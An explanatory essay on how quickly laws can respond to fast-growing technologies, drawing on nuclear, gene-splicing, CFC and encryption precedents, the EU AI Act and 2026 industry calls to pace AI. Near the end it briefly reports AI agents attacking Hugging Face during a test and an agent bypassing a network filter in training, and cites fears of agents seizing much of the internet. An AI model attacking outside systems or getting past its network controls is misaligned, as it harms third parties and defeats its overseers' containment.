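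Warning signs, such as an accident or a worrying test result, can help with this, especially if they activate a limit that lawmakers have already written. The lag might then be three months, instead of the full five years that follow when a warning only persuades lawmakers to start writing a law. In year 20 of the example, the hyperbolic technology would grow by about a third in three months, compared with 4,100-fold in five years.

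Most warning signs concern what a technology can do, but some concern how fast it is improving. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for instance, depends on whether progress has reached twice its earlier pace. This tests directly for acceleration but detects it late, because the growth rate on any hyperbola doubles only when half of the time to the singularity has passed. In the example, that happens in year 14, and a law that took another five years would arrive in year 19.

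The next table compares these rules.

| Rule | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Weakens ever more slowly | Weakens by the same factor every year | Weakens faster every year |
| Threshold that changes on an exponential schedule | Becomes too strict | Works if the assumed growth rate is right | Falls further and further behind |
| Limit set in advance | Works, though waiting would have cost little | Works if lawmakers identify the danger correctly | Works on the same condition, and avoids most of the lag |
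| Warning that starts lawmaking | Usually leaves enough time | Requires a constant safety margin | Requires a margin that keeps growing |
| Warning that activates a ready-made limit | Works | Requires a small margin | Works until growth becomes too fast even for the short lag |

All of these rules need enforcement. A ready-made limit is useful only if inspectors can find out who has crossed it and a court or agency can stop them. Enforcing the rule may take longer than activating it.

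### Preparing before the shape is clear

Uncertainty about the shape is a reason to prepare early, because waiting is much more harmful under one curve than under the others. If a government considers all three curves in the example equally likely, it would expect the technology to grow about 32-fold on average in the five years after a warning in year 15, and the hyperbola would account for 93% of that average. Even if harm rises only with the number of doublings, the hyperbola would account for about 69% of the average harm.

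Waiting for better evidence can also leave too little time to act on it, because the data become convincing only after growth has accelerated a good deal. A late response does very little harm if growth is linear but more if it is exponential or explosive, so a government that waits is betting that growth is linear.

A second calculation with invented numbers shows the limits of this argument. If preparation costs $20 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage under explosive growth but none otherwise, it is worthwhile when the chance of explosive growth is above 4%. But nobody knows how large the damage would be, and a large enough guess could justify almost any precaution against almost any technology. The calculation therefore can't replace evidence that a particular danger is plausible.

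The argument is strongest for preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse. Governments can measure capabilities, train inspectors, require companies to report accidents and draft emergency rules without slowing technological development. These measures shorten the response lag, which also helps if growth is a fast exponential. If growth proves slow, the main loss is money and time.

Strict limits are much harder to justify on uncertainty alone. In the example, delaying an exponential technology by six months makes it 16% less capable at every later date, and people also lose 16% of its benefits if those are proportional to its capability. If the technology finds new medicines, some patients would die waiting for them. Early rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford the paperwork. The surveillance that Suleyman worries about would do harm even if the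 danger never arrived.

Governments can limit these costs by giving early rules an expiry date, so that a rule ends unless new evidence supports it. However, this gives companies a reason to wait the rule out, and the rule could expire just before growth accelerates. People who remember several warnings that did not come true may also be less willing to accept a limit when they need one.

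## How much has containment depended on the speed of growth in practice?

In four well-documented cases, containment depended less on how fast a technology grew than on how many people could produce it. Governments limited nuclear weapons to a few countries even as the bombs improved rapidly, but they failed to contain strong encryption, which had hardly changed in years. AI has something in common with both, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, but anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it.

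### Four attempts at a limit

The table gives the response lag for each case.

| Technology | First warning | Working limit | Response lag | Speed of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 25 years | Largest yield doubled about every 17 months until 1961 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Moratorium in 1974, US rules in 1976 | 1 to 3 years | Fast, but hard to measure |
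| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | 15 years | More than 10% a year until 1974 |
| Strong encryption | Before 1991 | Export controls already in force | None | Little change since 1977 |

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said there might be ten by 1970. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) also quotes him as fearing "15 or 20 or 25" during the 1970s. More than sixty years later, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts only nine nuclear-armed countries.

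Nuclear technology grew very quickly during the response lag. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, about 50 million. The world's stock of warheads rose from fewer than ten in 1946 to about 38,000 in 1970, doubling every two years on average. The treaty came far too late to prevent this build-up, as the theory of response lags would predict, but it helped limit the number of countries with the bomb.

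The number of countries with nuclear weapons stayed low mainly because bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large, expensive plants, which satellites can often detect and inspectors can visit. Kennedy (1959), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, Dave Epps Memorial Dinner*, warned against assuming that few countries could match the know-how, industry and resources behind the American bomb. He was right that many countries could build one, but most of them chose not to. American allies such as West Germany and Japan relied on US protection instead, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

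Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. In a speech that June, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) reproduces, he said a ban would help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. So he had a reason to stress the worst case, and some of the 25 countries might never have built a bomb anyway. The difference between 25 and nine probably exaggerates what containment achieved.

The response to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, came much faster. Scientists raised safety concerns at a conference in June 1973, and in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, such as putting genes for toxins into bacteria. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the scientists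 it funded.

The moratorium held, as far as anyone knows. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on NIH money, and the scientists had asked for the pause themselves. The pause was also short, and researchers could soon continue more safely by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH had relaxed most of the rules by the early 1980s because the feared accidents had not happened. Asilomar is therefore a good example of a fast response, but weak evidence that a pause can contain a real danger under strong commercial pressure.

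The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Production of the two main CFCs was roughly the same in 1987 as in 1974, largely because manufacturers had switched to other propellants in spray cans. If production had kept growing by 10% a year, it would have more than tripled by 1987.

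A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer ones to switch. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the rise from atmospheric measurements and traced much of it to eastern China. The 15-year lag did less harm than it might have because the ozone layer can recover over several decades.

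The United States failed to contain strong encryption even though it already treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. One of its main methods had been public since 1977. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years without charging him, and the government removed most of the controls in 2000.

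US export controls on encryption led large companies to sell weaker versions of their software abroad for years. But the controls could not stop individuals from copying a program for free, and a 1999 survey found more than 800 encryption products from outside the United States.

### Which conditions mattered most

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Yes | No | No | No |
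| High cost of entry | Yes | Moderate | Yes | No |
| Easy to detect | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes | No |
| Acceptable substitute | For US allies | Safer bacteria | Yes | No |
| Limit held | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |

Growth rates explain these outcomes poorly. Nuclear weapons improved fastest on any available measure, while encryption was the most mature of the four technologies when governments tried to contain it. The number of producers explains them much better. A small group is easier to watch and persuade, and each member has more reason to comply if it knows the others will.

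Scarce materials and high costs help containment partly by keeping the number of producers small. Substitutes make people more willing to accept a limit. The US government offered the Clipper chip as a substitute for other encryption, but it gave officials a way to read the messages, and hardly anyone wanted it.

Four cases can't establish which of these conditions matters most. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, and they rarely change one at a time. The cases are also a biased sample, because governments tend to attempt limits where they expect to succeed, and historians remember treaties better than proposals that went nowhere. Technologies that spread before anyone tried to stop them, such as the printing press in much of Europe, seldom appear on such lists. Including these missing cases would probably make containment look much less successful.

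The list also contains no technology whose growth kept accelerating for decades. Nuclear yields rose very quickly for sixteen years, then stopped rising because larger bombs had little military use. These cases show that containment can last through a burst of fast growth, but not whether it would last through a long period of explosive growth.

### Seven years for a European law

A broad new law can take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main parts apply at different times.

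| Part of the Act | Applies from | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

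The EU postponed the last two dates through an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The length of task that AI can complete would grow about 5,000-fold between the Act's proposal and December 2027 if it doubled every 196 days, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. If it doubled every four months, it would grow 16-fold during the 16-month postponement alone.

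These figures overstate the harm from delay for many uses. A hiring system can do harm by being unfair even if it isn't very capable, and more capable systems are not necessarily more unfair. The lag matters more for general-purpose models, whose potential for misuse grows with their abilities. The Commission's original proposal had no special rules for these models, but legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the duties began to apply less than three years after its release. Legislators can therefore respond faster by amending a law already under negotiation than by starting a new one.

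Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A few months later, he wrote that American legislation also takes time to pass, so AI companies should agree on voluntary standards in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

### How long a lead lasts

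The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download the model and run or modify it. The developer can't recall those copies. Any safeguard that depends on controlling access to a leading closed model therefore works only until an open model can do the same things.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, cites Epoch's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. The comparison is useful because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, although some open models come from elsewhere and some Chinese models are closed. Both figures are based on release dates, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because US companies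 often use their best models internally before releasing them.

Suppose open models are seven months behind the best closed models. If capability doubles every four months, the closed models are always about 3.4 times as capable. The authorities then have seven months to prepare for each new danger, for instance by using a closed model to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

If capability accelerates until it doubles every two months, the time authorities have to prepare for each danger depends on what keeps the followers behind. If the followers repeat the leaders' progress seven months later, the authorities still have seven months, but the leaders become about 11 times as capable in that time, so more new dangers may arrive at once. If the followers instead stay 3.4 times less capable, their lag shrinks to three and a half months. Leaders who automate research first could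 also pull away from everyone else. Even a seven-month lag is far shorter than the time it took to negotiate and enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

### Chips as a point of control

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia designs a large share of them. Three companies supply nearly all the special memory these chips need. A government that can influence a few of these companies can limit who trains the largest models.

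The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. According to ChinaTalk, leading American AI companies have access to about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should give American companies a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that lead by distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones.

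A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. By this arithmetic, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. But if progress became twice as fast for everyone, the same 16-fold advantage would give a lead of only six and a half months. If growth is explosive, a fixed advantage in chips gives a shorter and shorter lead.

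Chips are also harder to control than uranium. Factories make millions of them for ordinary businesses, smugglers can carry them, and foreign customers can use them over the internet. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so chip controls do little to limit a model that anyone can download.

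Governments must also want to use their control. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. Amodei now wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end Chinese access to data centres outside China, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

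### The calls for a slowdown

In 2026, many of the people building advanced AI asked for its development to slow down. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed the public statement "Pacing the Frontier", including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Pachocki later wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards.

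In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take control of much of the internet within six to twelve months.

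His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on progress, and governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. In terms of the historical cases, the evaluators would make AI development easier to detect, and the other two steps would depend on there being few leading producers.

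Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Waiting for more capable models is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's problem of acting before the harm is known, but it also means starting when competition is much stronger.

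### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. In September, an AI agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI then halted most other work in which its most capable models used tools.

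*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company used the time to move staff to security work and repair more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said no incident had caused the delay.

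These pauses show that a company can respond within weeks when it controls the technology. They were also short. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves a model about 20% less capable at any given date than it would otherwise be.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law requiring such a wait, along with risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, and safety that improves along with capability. InfoCom and Global News report that he suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Global News links the shorter voluntary wait to competition and investor pressure.

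A legal waiting period could change the shape of the growth curve, because it would set a minimum for Ord's generation time and so rule out a singularity. But a short wait would still allow extremely fast growth. If each generation of AI doubled the speed of research and training took almost no time, research speed could double about four times a year with a 90-day wait and 26 times with a 14-day wait.

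The effect today would be smaller, because a large training run already takes about three months. Adding 14 days would lengthen each cycle by about 15%, and adding 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about 67% to 100%. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

Critics doubt that the plan goes far enough. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI says that even the proposed legal waiting periods would let progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, supports many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

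Outside evaluators may also see less than Amodei promised. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, evaluators would find it difficult to check whether a company was respecting a waiting period.

### Opposition in Washington and Beijing

The US government has resisted mandatory limits throughout 2026. In May, Trump postponed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily share new models with the government before release, saying it might get in the way of America's lead. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that one draft allowed up to 90 days for review, while some companies wanted about 14. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Trump's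 adviser David Sacks persuaded him to drop the order, but other officials later got him to sign a weaker version.

After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and said the country that won the AI race would win overall. Sacks argued that worried companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

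Anthropic's pauses partly support Sacks, since the company did act alone. But it chose a waiting period at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei, its chief executive, wants for everyone, which suggests that competition limits what a single company will do. At the end of September the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with leading AI companies. The vice president praised this approach as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei welcomed the agreement but warned that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

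Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter limits. They introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

China has not agreed to slow down either. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The same opinion piece argues that China has little reason to accept a limit while it is catching up and can build power plants faster. Amodei's plan also combines the slowdown with tighter export controls, which makes it easier for Chinese officials to see the plan as a way to preserve America's lead.

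ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing that lead. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy them. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

How much that helps depends on how long a slowdown must last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China, then resume slowly if the talks failed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be only 13 or 14 months behind even if they could learn nothing from American ones. A slowdown of a few months could fit within that margin, but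 one lasting several years would need China's cooperation.
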